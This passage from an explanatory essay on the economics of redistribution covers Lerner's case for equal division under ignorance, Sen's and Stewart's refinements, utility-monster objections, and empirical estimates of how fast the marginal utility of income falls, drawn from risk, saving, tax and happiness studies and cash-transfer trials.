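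This assumption matters less when the gap is wide. In the earlier example of two people with £200,000 and £20,000 and logarithmic utility, suppose that one gets twice as much utility as the other from the same proportional rise in income, but we do not know which. Under Sen's partial comparability, we can be sure that transfers raise total utility until the incomes reach about £146,700 and £73,300, whichever person benefits more. We need to assume even odds only to justify the remaining transfers, which bring both people to £110,000. If the odds are even, about 89 percent of the expected gain comes from the earlier transfers.

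### Sen's theorem and the cautious planner

Lerner judged a division by the sum of utilities. Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, showed that Lerner's conclusion in favor of equal division also holds for many other measures of social welfare. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, sets out the theorem. It applies when there is a fixed sum to divide, nobody's marginal utility rises with income, and every way of matching utility curves to people is equally likely. Social welfare must rise with people's utilities and not depend on who has which utility. It must also be concave, which means that the average of two sets of utilities gives at least as much social welfare as the average of the two sets' social welfare. The plain sum meets this condition, and so do rules that give extra weight to people with low utility.

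The proof rests on averaging. Let F(a, b) be social welfare when the person with the greater capacity has £a and the other has £b. If we give one person £80 and the other £20 without knowing who is who, F(80, 20) and F(20, 80) are equally likely. These two divisions average out to £50 each, and concavity implies that

F(50, 50) ≥ ½F(80, 20) + ½F(20, 80).

For the plain sum, this means that 21.2 is at least 20.1. With more people there are more ways to match incomes to curves, but averaging over them still gives equal shares. Thistle (2007), in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, relaxes several of the conditions, including equal probabilities, and finds that the less we can measure and compare utilities, the more we need to know about who is likely to have which curve.

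The same inequality leads to a version of the theorem without probabilities. If two possible totals average no more than 21.2, the lower one cannot exceed 21.2. So a planner who wants the highest guaranteed total, a policy called maximin, should choose equal shares, which guarantee 21.2, over the 80/20 split, which guarantees only 17.9. This policy protects the total against the worst possible matching of incomes to capacities, whereas the philosopher John Rawls's better-known maximin principle concerns the position of the worst-off person.

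After Lerner and two other economists, William Breit and William Culbertson, rejected each other's proofs of the theorem, McManus, Walton and colleagues (1972) set out to give it a sound logical basis in *Distributional Equality and Aggregate Utility*. They concluded that "the worrisome hypothesis of equal probability is not necessary for Lerner's conclusion". Sen also proved a maximin version, which assumes that anyone might have any of the curves and that no curve falls without limit.

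But maximin can be absurdly cautious. Stewart gives an example with a hundred possible states of the world. One option yields a millionth of a unit of utility in every state. The other yields a ten-millionth in one state and 10⁶⁰ in each of the other ninety-nine. Maximin requires choosing the first option because its worst result is very slightly better.

### Does ignorance mean even odds?

Because nobody knows who has which capacity, Lerner treated each possibility as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and many of them distrust it. The economist J. de V. Graaff wrote in 1957, "From absolute ignorance we can derive nothing but absolute ignorance". Little had made the same point in 1950.

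Stewart tests this complaint with imprecise probabilities, a theory in which a person may hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For a completely ignorant planner, this set includes every probability between 0 and 1 that Grace has the greater capacity. The expected total from giving her £80 then ranges from 17.9 to 22.4, while equal shares give 21.2 whatever the probability. Theorists disagree about how to choose between options with such ranges. Stewart considers six rules for doing so, and they give different answers in the £100 example.

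| Rule | What it permits | Permitted divisions of the £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The option with the highest bottom of its range | £50 each |
| Γ-maximax | The option with the highest top of its range | £80 / £20, either way round |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one probability | Any that leaves each person at least £20 |
| E-admissibility, then Γ-maximin | The E-admissible option with the highest bottom of its range | £50 each |
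| Maximality | Any option that no single rival beats under every probability | Any that leaves each person at least £20 |
| Interval dominance | Any option whose top is no lower than any rival's bottom | Any that leaves each person at least £2 |

Stewart proves that five of these rules always permit equal division, and that Γ-maximax can forbid it. Little and Graaff were therefore wrong that nothing follows from ignorance. But most of the rules also permit very unequal divisions. If one person's utility is x and the other's is √x, E-admissibility allows a planner to give one of them $99.75 out of $100. The expected total is then between 10.24 and 100.25, compared with 57.07 for equal shares. When social welfare is strictly averse to inequality between people's utilities, Stewart shows that equal division is the only choice under Γ-maximin and under the rule that uses Γ-maximin as a tie-breaker.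 The other four rules do not require it even then.

Stewart writes that some readers may take this as good news for equality, because equal division is at least permissible under nearly every rule. Others may conclude that choosing under ignorance is a poor test of fairness if it permits such lopsided results.

The complaint about even odds is weaker than it looks in a case like Grace and Hugh's, where we know only the two people's names. A planner who gives Grace £80 has no reason to prefer her to Hugh, and so should not object to tossing a coin for the larger share. The coin makes the odds even, whatever their capacities are, and the expected total falls to 20.1. To defend the unequal split, the planner would have to pick Grace for no reason and also refuse to toss the coin. But governments know which of their citizens are rich, old or ill, and any of these facts might be evidence about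 capacity.

### Pleasure machines and the utility monster

Friedman thought that Lerner's appeal to ignorance undermined his aim. Suppose someone invents a way to measure people's capacity for satisfaction and finds a hundred Americans who are enormously efficient "pleasure machines". To maximise total utility, the state would have to give each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman, who took the argument from the Chicago economist Henry Simons, asked whether Lerner would accept this division. If not, Lerner must have valued equality for its own sake. Friedman concluded that equality is a more fundamental aim than maximising total utility.

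To justify an income thousands of times larger than other people's, someone would need a very unusual capacity to benefit from money. Total utility is highest when a person with k times the ordinary capacity receives k^(1/η) times the ordinary income, where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. To justify 10,000 times the ordinary income, someone would need 100 times the ordinary capacity if η is 0.5, 10,000 times if η is 1 (logarithmic utility), and 100 million times if η is 2. The faster marginal utility falls, the less the best division of income depends on differences in capacity.

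Friedman anticipated the reply that nobody can make such measurements. He said that capacity could hardly be relevant when we cannot measure it and irrelevant when we can. He was right, so a utilitarian has to accept the unequal division if the measurements are ever made. But the original argument need not have been a disguise for some other aim. A doctor who cannot test for an allergy may give every patient the same safe drug and change the prescriptions once a test exists, aiming to cure people in both cases. Lerner's own conclusion applied only to people who want the largest total satisfaction, and only while they lack the measurements.

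In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the objection with a "utility monster", an individual who always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for the monster's benefit. But for the monster to take everything, its marginal utility must stay above other people's even when they are close to starving. This can't happen on the logarithmic curve, because a person's marginal utility grows without limit as their income approaches zero. A monster with a million times the ordinary capacity, living among a million ordinary people, would get half of all income, and each of the others would keep about half of what they would have had under equal division. Most people would still find this result shocking, so diminishing marginal utility reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

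In the blog post *Negative Utility Monsters* (2018), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes a standard reply, which is that we may not be able to imagine the case properly. The outcome does not look good to us, which suggests that we are failing to picture a life good enough to outweigh everyone else's suffering. This is a fair reason to distrust our reaction to a monster with the wellbeing of a million people, but it does not help with more ordinary differences, where one person benefits only two or three times as much as another from the same money.

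In Chappell's later paper, *Negative Utility Monsters*, the monster starts out in massive suffering, which other people's sacrifices would relieve. Many of us would now agree that the monster's relief should outweigh smaller harms to others, even though the sums are the same as before. Chappell's blog post *Num Nums* (2021) suggests that we may agree because we think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

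Chappell is right that the contrast weakens Nozick's case against giving large benefits priority over small ones. But if the explanation is correct, it also counts against maximising the unweighted total of utility, which counts each unit equally, whoever receives it.

### The person who gets less from every pound

Sen's objection that utilitarianism gives less to people who are already disadvantaged is harder to dismiss as fantasy than examples with monsters. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) described a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard". Utilitarianism would also give the disabled person less income, leaving them doubly worse off.

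Suppose we now know that Hugh is the disabled person. Total utility is highest when he gets £20 and Grace gets £80. Compared with equal shares, this raises the total by only 1.1, but it takes Grace from twice Hugh's utility (14.1 against 7.1) to four times his (17.9 against 4.5). To give them the same utility, we would have to give Hugh the £80 and Grace the £20, which leaves each of them with 8.9. The total is then 17.9, and this is the division we treated as the harmful mistake in Lerner's argument.

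Sen's objection concerns people who are worse off overall and also get less from an extra pound. He recognised that a person with low total utility may still get a great deal from an extra pound, and a utilitarian would then give them more money, not less. This is probably common, since extra income may pay for a wheelchair or for help at home. Tesfatsion extended Lerner's argument to people with different subsistence needs. If Hugh had to spend £20 on care before money did him any other good, and his capacity were otherwise unknown, the best division would be £60 for him and £40 for Grace.

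Sen also assumed that utility describes how people actually fare. One could define Hugh's marginal utility as higher because his claim is more important, but then "utility" would only record an earlier moral judgement. Sen argued that disadvantage should have some weight, without assuming that it must always take priority. Maximising the total gives it no weight. When everyone has the same utility curve, equal incomes also produce equal utilities, but Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity".

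Utilitarians reply that they already treat people as equals. According to Sen, the philosopher Richard Hare held that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism, and Harsanyi argued that any other view discriminates unfairly between equally urgent needs. If the last pound does more for Grace, they would say, giving it to Hugh counts her interests for less than his. Sen answers that the size of the next benefit is one measure of what people need, and how well they are doing overall is another. Where the two conflict, as they do here, we cannot choose between them by appealing to equal interests.

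Page proposes a compromise in which the state presumes that everyone has the same utility curve for income unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. It would make exceptions only in compelling cases such as physical disability, where it would pay compensation. Someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be might reasonably accept a lower expected utility to avoid the risk of being miserable. Page presents this as a form of utilitarianism, though an unusual one. It does not maximize total utility in the case Sen raised, because the state would pay Hugh more even if the money would have done more for Grace.

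Sen's 1973 theorem covers these other aims too. The table shows four rules for judging social welfare, all of which meet its conditions.

| Social welfare | Grace's share if we know she has twice Hugh's capacity | Her share if we know nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities, u | £80 | £50 |
| Sum of √u | £61 | £50 |
| Sum of ln u | £50 | £50 |
| Sum of −1/u | £39 | £50 |

Rules further down the table give more weight to the person with less utility. People who disagree about how to treat Hugh can therefore all accept Lerner's equal division as long as they do not know whose capacity is greater. But many disabilities are visible, and in those cases people have to decide whether they want the largest total utility.

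## How fast the value of money falls as people get richer

The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer, and so determines how much a transfer can achieve. The higher it is, the more a pound is worth to a poor person relative to a rich one. Economists have estimated η from how people gamble and save, how they divide money between strangers, and how happy they say they are. "Utility" here means wellbeing, although gambling and saving are direct evidence only of preferences.

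### Gambling and saving

If people choose the option with the highest average utility, and the standard formula describes their utility, we can work out η from a single choice. Suppose we offer someone a choice between a certain income and an even chance of £20,000 or £200,000 a year. The lower the certain income they would accept instead of the gamble, the higher their η.

| η | Certain income they like as much as the gamble |
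|---|---|
| 0.5 | £86,600 |
| 1 | £63,200 |
| 2 | £36,400 |
| 3 | £28,100 |
| 10 | £21,600 |

Economists usually estimate η from real decisions, and their results vary widely. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) mentions estimates near zero from a study of game-show contestants and above 10 from a study of insurance customers. η would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds. Someone with that value would take £20,500 for certain over the gamble in the table, and few people are that cautious.

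Publication bias is part of the problem. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) collected 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion from 92 studies and concluded that a preference for publishing large, statistically significant results had inflated the average about sevenfold. After correction, the average was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The value economists most often put into their models was 10. *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), the journal version, uses the same estimates.

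Saving gives η in a different way. When interest rates rise, people who plan ahead save more now and spend more later, so their spending grows faster. On the standard curve, the yearly growth of their spending is roughly

g = (r − d) / η,

where r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which they discount future wellbeing. People whose marginal utility falls quickly want to spend about the same every year, so they hardly respond to interest rates. If a rise of one percentage point speeds up the growth of spending by a third of a point, η is 3. According to Elminejad and colleagues, Havranek's 2015 review of this research made a third the best guess.

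But the average response is a poor guide to the average η. If one study finds a response of 1 and another finds 0.2, their values of η are 1 and 5, which average 3, but the average response of 0.6 implies an η of 1.7. The method also assumes that people can borrow and save freely, and that what they spend this year does not affect how much they enjoy next year's spending. The second assumption is doubtful because people get used to a level of spending.

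Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, rejects both methods as measures of wellbeing. He objects to using gambles because, as Ben's example showed, a cautious person can make the same choices as someone whose wellbeing levels off as they get richer. He extends this objection to saving. A person may simply like to spend evenly over time, which would explain their saving however much an extra pound adds to their wellbeing.

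Both methods also study one person's choices at a time. To apply the result to a transfer, we have to assume that the rich and the poor have the same curve, measured in the same units.

### Dividing money between other people

Some economists infer η from income taxes, on the assumption that governments want every taxpayer to sacrifice the same amount of utility. If a is the share of income that a person pays in tax and m is the tax rate on their last pound, equal sacrifice on the standard curve requires

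1 − m = (1 − a)^η.

A tax that takes 20 percent of someone's income, and 30 percent of their last pound, fits this rule if η is 1.6. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) combined this method with three others, based on saving, insurance and the demand for food and similar goods, and arrived at a central estimate of 1.5.

Governments may not be aiming at equal sacrifice, though, since they also worry about work incentives and losing elections. Most estimates based on domestic policy lie between 1 and 2, while estimates based on foreign aid lie between about 0 and 1. The value of money does not fall more slowly with wealth when the money goes abroad, so the lower figures probably reflect how little weight governments give to foreigners.

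We can also ask people directly how they weigh money for richer and poorer people. *Who Should Get Money?* (Capozza and Srinivasan, 2024) reports two online experiments with about 4,000 Americans. Each decision-maker saw the real disposable incomes of two other people, who had each received $1,500 for the experiment. The decision-maker then chose between options that added money to one person's $1,500 or took it from the other's, sometimes reducing the combined total. On average, decision-makers would take $1.50 from one person to give $1 to someone with half the income. This corresponds to an η of about 0.6, and estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. About 65 percent of decision-makers gave more weight to poorer recipients.

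Unlike studies of gambling and saving, this method requires participants to compare people. But their answers mix beliefs about wellbeing with opinions about fairness. A participant may think that a poor person would benefit ten times as much and still hesitate to take money from someone who earned it. Other moral views raise the estimate. In an August 2025 poll of about 2,000 British adults, the median respondent considered a rise in life satisfaction from 2 to 3 about twice as important as a rise from 9 to 10. People with that view would favour the poor even if money were equally useful to everyone.

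In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Finnish researchers asked a representative sample how much loss they would accept when moving money from richer to poorer people. The answers predicted views on taxes and benefits, but the size of the estimates depended "dramatically" on how the question was worded.

Hammitt describes one more approach, which starts by assuming that some benefit is worth the same to everyone. Suppose a rich woman would pay £100 to avoid a tiny risk of death and a poor man would pay £20 to avoid the same risk. If avoiding it adds equally to their wellbeing, a pound is worth five times as much to him as to her. The comparison between people depends entirely on the assumption that the benefit is equal, and Robbins would have asked how anyone could check that.

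### Six surveys of happiness

Layard and colleagues, a group of British economists, measured wellbeing using six large surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. A typical question was "Taking all things together, how happy would you say you are?", and they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10.

They kept only people aged 30 to 55, whose income in one year is a reasonable guide to their usual income. They also dropped the 5 percent at each extreme whose incomes were unusually high or low given their other characteristics, because many of these figures were probably mistakes or temporary. They then tried values of η from 0 to 3 to find which best fitted the link between household income and happiness, after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and employment. They also allowed for differences between countries and years, so the estimate is not affected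 if Danes describe the same feelings more cheerfully than Poles do.

| Survey | Coverage | Observations | η (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | United States, 1972–2004 | 17,603 | 1.20 (0.91–1.48) |
| World Values Survey | 50 countries, 1981–2003 | 37,288 | 1.25 (1.05–1.45) |
| European Social Survey | Europe, 2002 and 2004 | 26,687 | 1.34 (1.12–1.55) |
| European Quality of Life Survey | 28 countries, 2003 | 8,175 | 1.19 (0.87–1.52) |
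| German Socio-Economic Panel | Germany, 1984–2005 | 78,877 | 1.26 (0.90–1.63) |
| British Household Panel Survey | Britain, 1996–2004 | 43,484 | 1.30 (0.97–1.62) |
| All six | | 212,114 | 1.26 (1.16–1.37) |

At 1.26, the gain from the £1,000 transfer is about 17.6 times the loss, compared with 9.7 times on Bernoulli's curve. Four of the six surveys could not rule out Bernoulli's value of 1 on their own, but the combined estimate rules it out. Estimates for different groups ranged from 1.13 for the least educated third to 1.44 for people who had never married, and 1.26 was within the margin of error for every group.

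The agreement is impressive compared with the results from gambling, but it depends on two assumptions. People must use the scale in roughly the same way whatever their income, and each point must represent the same amount of wellbeing. To support the first assumption, Layard and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of their own happiness correlate with ratings by their friends, and even by strangers. People's own ratings also correlate with activity in brain areas linked to good and bad feelings, and predict who will quit a job or leave a marriage.

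The German and British surveys interviewed the same people year after year, so Layard and colleagues could also compare each person with their own past. This removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament. Cheerful people, for example, tend both to earn more and to give higher ratings. The effect of extra income was smaller in these comparisons, partly because errors in recorded income matter more when one looks only at changes, but it still diminished in the same way as people got richer.

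They tested the second assumption in three ways. If points near the top of the scale stand for bigger differences in wellbeing than points lower down, the rich may gain more from money than their answers suggest.

- A statistical model estimated the gaps between the possible answers from the data, without assuming that they were equal. It lowered η from 1.26 to 1.23.
- In the German survey, happier people's ratings fluctuated less from year to year. If real wellbeing fluctuates equally at every level, the scale must be squeezed at the top. Stretching it to compensate gave an η of 1.24.
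- A third test compared how well people's circumstances predicted happiness in the happier and the less happy half of each sample. This gave 1.25.

The corrections are small because income explains little of the variation in happiness. In Germany, it took four times the income to raise happiness by one point, so most rich and poor people were on the same part of the scale. However, the tests also rely on assumptions. For example, happier people's ratings might fluctuate less because their lives are steadier, in which case the second test corrects for a distortion that doesn't exist.

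### Where the estimates stand

Kaiser (2023), in *The Welfare Cost of Inequality*, applied the same formula to the life satisfaction of about 745,000 people in 32 European countries and estimated η at 0.9. This is slightly below Bernoulli's value, while Layard and colleagues' estimate was slightly above it.

The average across 158 British and American studies, most of them about saving, is 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. This average looks more precise than the research behind it. Among the individual estimates from saving, about a quarter are above 5 and about a seventh are negative. A negative estimate would mean that each pound is worth more than the one before.

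| Evidence | η | Worth of the last pound to someone with a tenth of the income |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, economics studies (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 10 times |
| Risk, finance studies (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2–7 | 100 to 10 million times |
| Saving, from Havranek's average response | 3 | 1,000 times |
| Several British methods (Groom and Maddison) | 1.5 | 32 times |
| Average of 158 British and American studies | 1.6 | 41 times |
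| Happiness in six surveys (Layard and colleagues) | 1.26 | 18 times |
| Life satisfaction in Europe (Kaiser) | 0.9 | 8 times |
| Transfers between strangers (Capozza and Srinivasan) | 0.3–0.6 | 2 to 4 times |

Hammitt concludes that no method is solid and that governments must choose a value by judgement, perhaps guided by happiness surveys. This seems right if we need a single number. But Pigou's argument was about satisfaction, which only the happiness surveys try to measure, so for his purposes values of around 1 deserve the most trust. Judging the £1,000 transfer doesn't require an exact figure. Even at the lowest value in the table, 0.3, the last pound is worth twice as much to the poorer person, though the gain could then disappear if the richer person had twice the capacity for wellbeing.

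### Whether happiness stops rising

According to *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that people's overall evaluation of their lives kept rising with income, while their day-to-day emotional wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income only up to $75,000 a year. The popular claim that money stops buying happiness at about $75,000 comes from this study.

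The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth disagreed in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and collected 1.7 million answers. Both their momentary feelings and their life satisfaction rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $75,000 as below it.

This is evidence for diminishing marginal utility, though some people took it as evidence against it. Happiness that rises with the logarithm of income follows Bernoulli's curve, so an extra $10,000 adds 8.6 times as much happiness for someone with $25,000 as for someone with $250,000. The line is straight only because the chart gives equal space to each doubling of income. Kahneman and Deaton disagreed with Killingsworth about whether an extra dollar is worth little or nothing to people with high incomes, but either answer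 supports the first premise of the redistribution argument.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. According to *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (2025), they used quantile regression, which lets researchers compare, for example, the least happy fifth of people at one income with the least happy fifth at another. The plateau appeared only among the unhappiest people. For the other 80 to 85 percent, Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* reports, a 10 percent rise in income went with the same rise in happiness at every income level.

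The 2023 joint paper traced the original plateau to the survey questions. Kahneman and Deaton had asked people whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment the day before. Most people with a decent income said yes, so the measure had little room to rise and mainly identified those who were unhappy. But quantile regression compares the unhappiest people at $50,000 with a different group of people, the unhappiest at $300,000, so the plateau does not prove that a raise would do nothing for an unhappy high earner.

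Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster than the logarithm of income once incomes were high. An extra dollar could still be worth less to them as they got richer. It would keep its value only if the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income doubled each time income doubled.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* explains that Killingsworth later compared a large American sample with two groups of extremely wealthy people. BNN Bloomberg's *You Can Never Have Too Much Money, Happiness Researcher Finds* (2024) reports that both millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people who earned more than $500,000 a year. CBS News reports that one group, with $3 million to $7.9 million in assets, was far more satisfied with life than people with six-figure incomes.

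Bernoulli's curve predicts this too. It never becomes flat, and going from $500,000 to $50 million adds as much happiness as going from $5,000 to $500,000. But on this curve, a dollar is worth only a thousandth as much to someone with $50 million a year as to someone with $50,000. The comparison is also rough, because some people were chosen for their wealth and others were sorted by income.

Kaiser found a plateau in life satisfaction in Europe, although neither Killingsworth nor Kahneman and Deaton had found one in life satisfaction. When he let the curve take almost any shape, it became nearly flat at a household income of about €70,000. Going from €30,000 to €60,000 added 0.245 points on the 0 to 10 scale, while going from €70,000 to €140,000 added 0.007. A logarithmic curve fitted to the same data predicts 0.283 points for each doubling.

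The same data gave an η of only 0.9 because the standard formula describes the whole curve with one number, and most Europeans have incomes well below €70,000, where the curve bends gently. Kaiser's flexible curve also fitted barely better than the logarithm, explaining 23.0 percent of the variation in life satisfaction against 22.8 percent. He suggests that Europeans and Americans may react differently to high incomes. His surveys include few people with very high incomes, so the top of the curve is the least certain part.

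If he is right about the plateau, using a single η understates the case for taxing Europeans with high incomes. On his curve, doubling someone's income from €70,000 barely benefits them, so halving it from €140,000 would barely harm them, at least once they had adjusted.

### Experiments that gave people money

Surveys cannot fully rule out the possibility that happiness raises people's incomes. In 2022 the psychologists Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn published an experiment that avoids this problem. Two wealthy donors provided $2 million, which the researchers gave to 200 people in gifts of $10,000. The recipients lived in three poorer countries (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) and four richer ones (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States), and had signed up through Twitter. Another 100 people received nothing. Because the researchers chose the recipients at random, any lasting difference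 between the groups must come from the gift or from chance differences in who was chosen.

The recipients became happier than the others, and those in the poorer countries gained three times as much as those in the richer ones. Caspar Kaiser and the economist Andrew Oswald, in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, credit the experiment with putting the link between money and wellbeing "on firm causal foundations". They note that the effects lasted at least six months. But Dwyer and Dunn did not measure how much happiness the donors lost by giving. They inferred from earlier research that two millionaires would lose much less happiness than 200 recipients gained.

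Larger payments have had weaker results in the United States. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that the money greatly reduced stress and improved access to food, but that these gains were short-lived. Mental health was no better after the first year, and by the second year the researchers could rule out even very small improvements.

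Happiness surveys gave reason to expect only a modest effect. The payments raised household incomes by about 40 percent. That should add 0.24 points on a 0 to 10 scale using the slope Layard and colleagues found in Germany, or 0.14 using Kaiser's European slope. An experiment with 3,000 people could easily miss the smaller effect. But gains appeared early and then disappeared, which suggests that people got used to the money or that their problems eventually offset its benefit.

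In another American trial, Ania Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave more than 5,000 people in poverty either a single payment of $2,000 or $500, or nothing. The recipients spent more for a few weeks, but in surveys over the following months they reported no better finances, health or mood than people who got nothing, and they reported slightly worse results on some questions. The researchers suspected that having some money made people more aware of the needs it couldn't meet. If so, survey answers may miss part of the benefit.

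Trials in poorer countries have been more encouraging. Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Paying for Happiness*, studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, where half of the village clusters were randomly selected to receive regular payments. After a year's worth of payments, the heads of recipient households were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to expect a better future. None of the changes in spending, food security or hopefulness explained the gain on its own. *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income* covers low- and middle-income countries, and all seven of its studies of general mental health found improvements.

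However, the average effect is small. In 2022, Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen combined 45 studies of about 117,000 people and found that cash improved wellbeing and mental health by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation after about two years. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* reports that the gains in their review faded after the payments ended. It also describes a programme in Ecuador whose monthly payments were worth a tenth of household income. These payments improved young children's development in the poorest families but left the mothers' mental health unchanged or slightly worse. They also seem to have increased emotional violence in the homes of mothers who had little schooling but more than their partners.

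These trials show that giving people money can improve their wellbeing, but doesn't always. They provide little evidence about η because nearly all of them gave money only to poor people. Dwyer and Dunn come closest to measuring how the effect changes with income, but their sample was small. A test of redistribution would also need to take money from rich people at random, and few would be likely to volunteer.

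### What a point on the scale is worth

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that happiness surveys can hardly ever show which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose a survey allows three answers. Everyone in the first group says "pretty happy", while the second group splits evenly between "not too happy" and "very happy". If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, the groups tie. If we score them 0, 1 and 3, the second group is happier, and if we score them 0, 2 and 3, the first group is. The answers only rank levels of happiness, so they give no reason to prefer one scoring over another. Bond and Lang showed that a different scoring could reverse each of nine well-known findings about happiness.

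This is the ordinalist objection applied to survey answers instead of purchases. It could also undermine the conclusions drawn from the experiments. Kaiser and Oswald point out that Dwyer and Dunn's conclusion depends on the unknown function that turns feelings into reports. If richer recipients started nearer the top of the scale, and each point there represents a larger change in happiness, a small rise in their answers could represent as much added happiness as a large rise in a poor person's.

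Suppose reported happiness rises by 0.7 points for each unit of log income, as in Germany, and each point on the scale is worth s times as much as the point below it. The true η is then 1 − 0.7 ln s, so we can work out how unequal the points would have to be to produce any given η.

| Worth of each point compared with the one below | Worth of going from 9 to 10 compared with going from 1 to 2 | True η |
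|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 1/256 | 1.49 |
| Equal | Equal | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 26 times | 0.72 |
| 2 times | 256 times | 0.51 |
| 4.2 times | 92,000 times | 0 |

A pound would be worth the same to rich and poor only if going from 9 to 10 on the survey scale added 92,000 times as much wellbeing as going from 1 to 2. Almost nobody would describe their life that way. Bond and Lang are right that survey answers cannot rule this out, but we also know something about what the answers mean. Their objection is more serious for the size of η. On a less extreme scale, where each point adds 50% more wellbeing than the last, η would fall to 0.72.

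If points near the top of the scale are worth more, a given rise in income does more for people who are already happy for other reasons, such as a good marriage. To maximise total wellbeing, the state would then also have to favour happier people over less happy people with the same income.

To test how people use such scales, Oswald in 2008 asked people to rate how tall they were and compared the ratings with their measured heights. Among people of the same sex, the ratings rose with height in nearly a straight line, though rating one's height is surely easier than rating one's life. Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik have argued that most findings about happiness would reverse only if people used the scale very unevenly.

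Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed a test based on response times in *Happy Times* (2023). People answer faster when their feelings are far from the borderline between two answers, so response times contain information that the answers leave out. Some of the usual statistical assumptions failed this test, but the evidence was broadly consistent with the conclusions researchers draw from them.

People may also differ from one another in how they use the scale. Researchers can test this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person, or something with an objective answer, and comparing the ratings. Kaiser interprets the studies of imaginary people as showing only small differences. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 Americans such questions in 2023 and found substantial differences, which varied with age, education and other characteristics. Correcting for these differences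 changed some findings about wellbeing but not others. The concern for redistribution is that the rich may use the scale differently from the poor, and Robbins could fairly say that the surveys have not ruled this out. But on Bernoulli's curve, the rich would have to understate their gains from money nearly tenfold to reverse the conclusion about the £1,000 transfer.

### Wealth, income and rank

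Most of this research measures income, but people who want to redistribute are often thinking of wealth, which needs a different value of η. Spending needs another, and estimates from saving describe how the value of money falls as spending rises. In Pigou's example, one man has twenty times another's income but spends only five times as much. If η for spending is 1.5, the last pound is worth 11 times as much to the poorer man when we compare their spending, but 89 times as much if we wrongly use their incomes. We avoid this mistake with happiness surveys as long as we apply their estimates to income.

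Lottery prizes show what happens when someone's wealth rises and little else changes. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe a study of 137 winners of medium-sized British prizes, averaging about $200,000. The winners had more mental stress in the year they won, but slightly better psychological wellbeing two years later. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that large prizes in Sweden raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Donnelly and colleagues also describe a survey in which 49 of the richest Americans from the 1983 Forbes list, each worth over $125 million, were only somewhat happier than average earners who lived nearby.

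People may also care more about their rank in wealth than about how much money they have. If only rank mattered, redistribution could not raise total wellbeing, because anyone who climbs a place pushes someone else down. For example, if a poor man gets £1,000, everyone he overtakes drops a place.

*Income and Well-Being* reports that higher income reduced negative emotions, whether income was measured in money or relative to other people's, but that only higher relative income increased positive emotions. But *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that people felt better day to day as their country grew richer. Growth cannot raise everyone's relative income, so something else must explain this improvement, though the study does not claim that growth caused it.

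Suppose wellbeing depends both on income y and on how it compares with Y, the average income of the people someone compares themselves with:

u = a ln y + b ln(y/Y).

A survey of individuals will find a slope of a + b, because it compares people who are ahead of their neighbours with people who are behind. If the state raises the incomes of all the poor by 5 percent, and they compare themselves with each other, each of them gains only a ln 1.05. Pigou's point about the pleasure of being richer than others therefore applies to the poor too. If a and b are the same for everyone, gains and losses shrink in the same proportion, so the transfer still raises total utility, but by less than the survey slope would imply.

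Rank might also explain part of the curve. Someone who doubles an income of €30,000 overtakes a large share of the population, while someone who doubles an income of €70,000 overtakes few people, because few earn more than €70,000 to begin with. Kaiser's plateau could therefore partly reflect how incomes are spread across Europe rather than how much good the money does. He warns that his data do not show whom people compare themselves with, and he treats his estimates of these effects as tentative.

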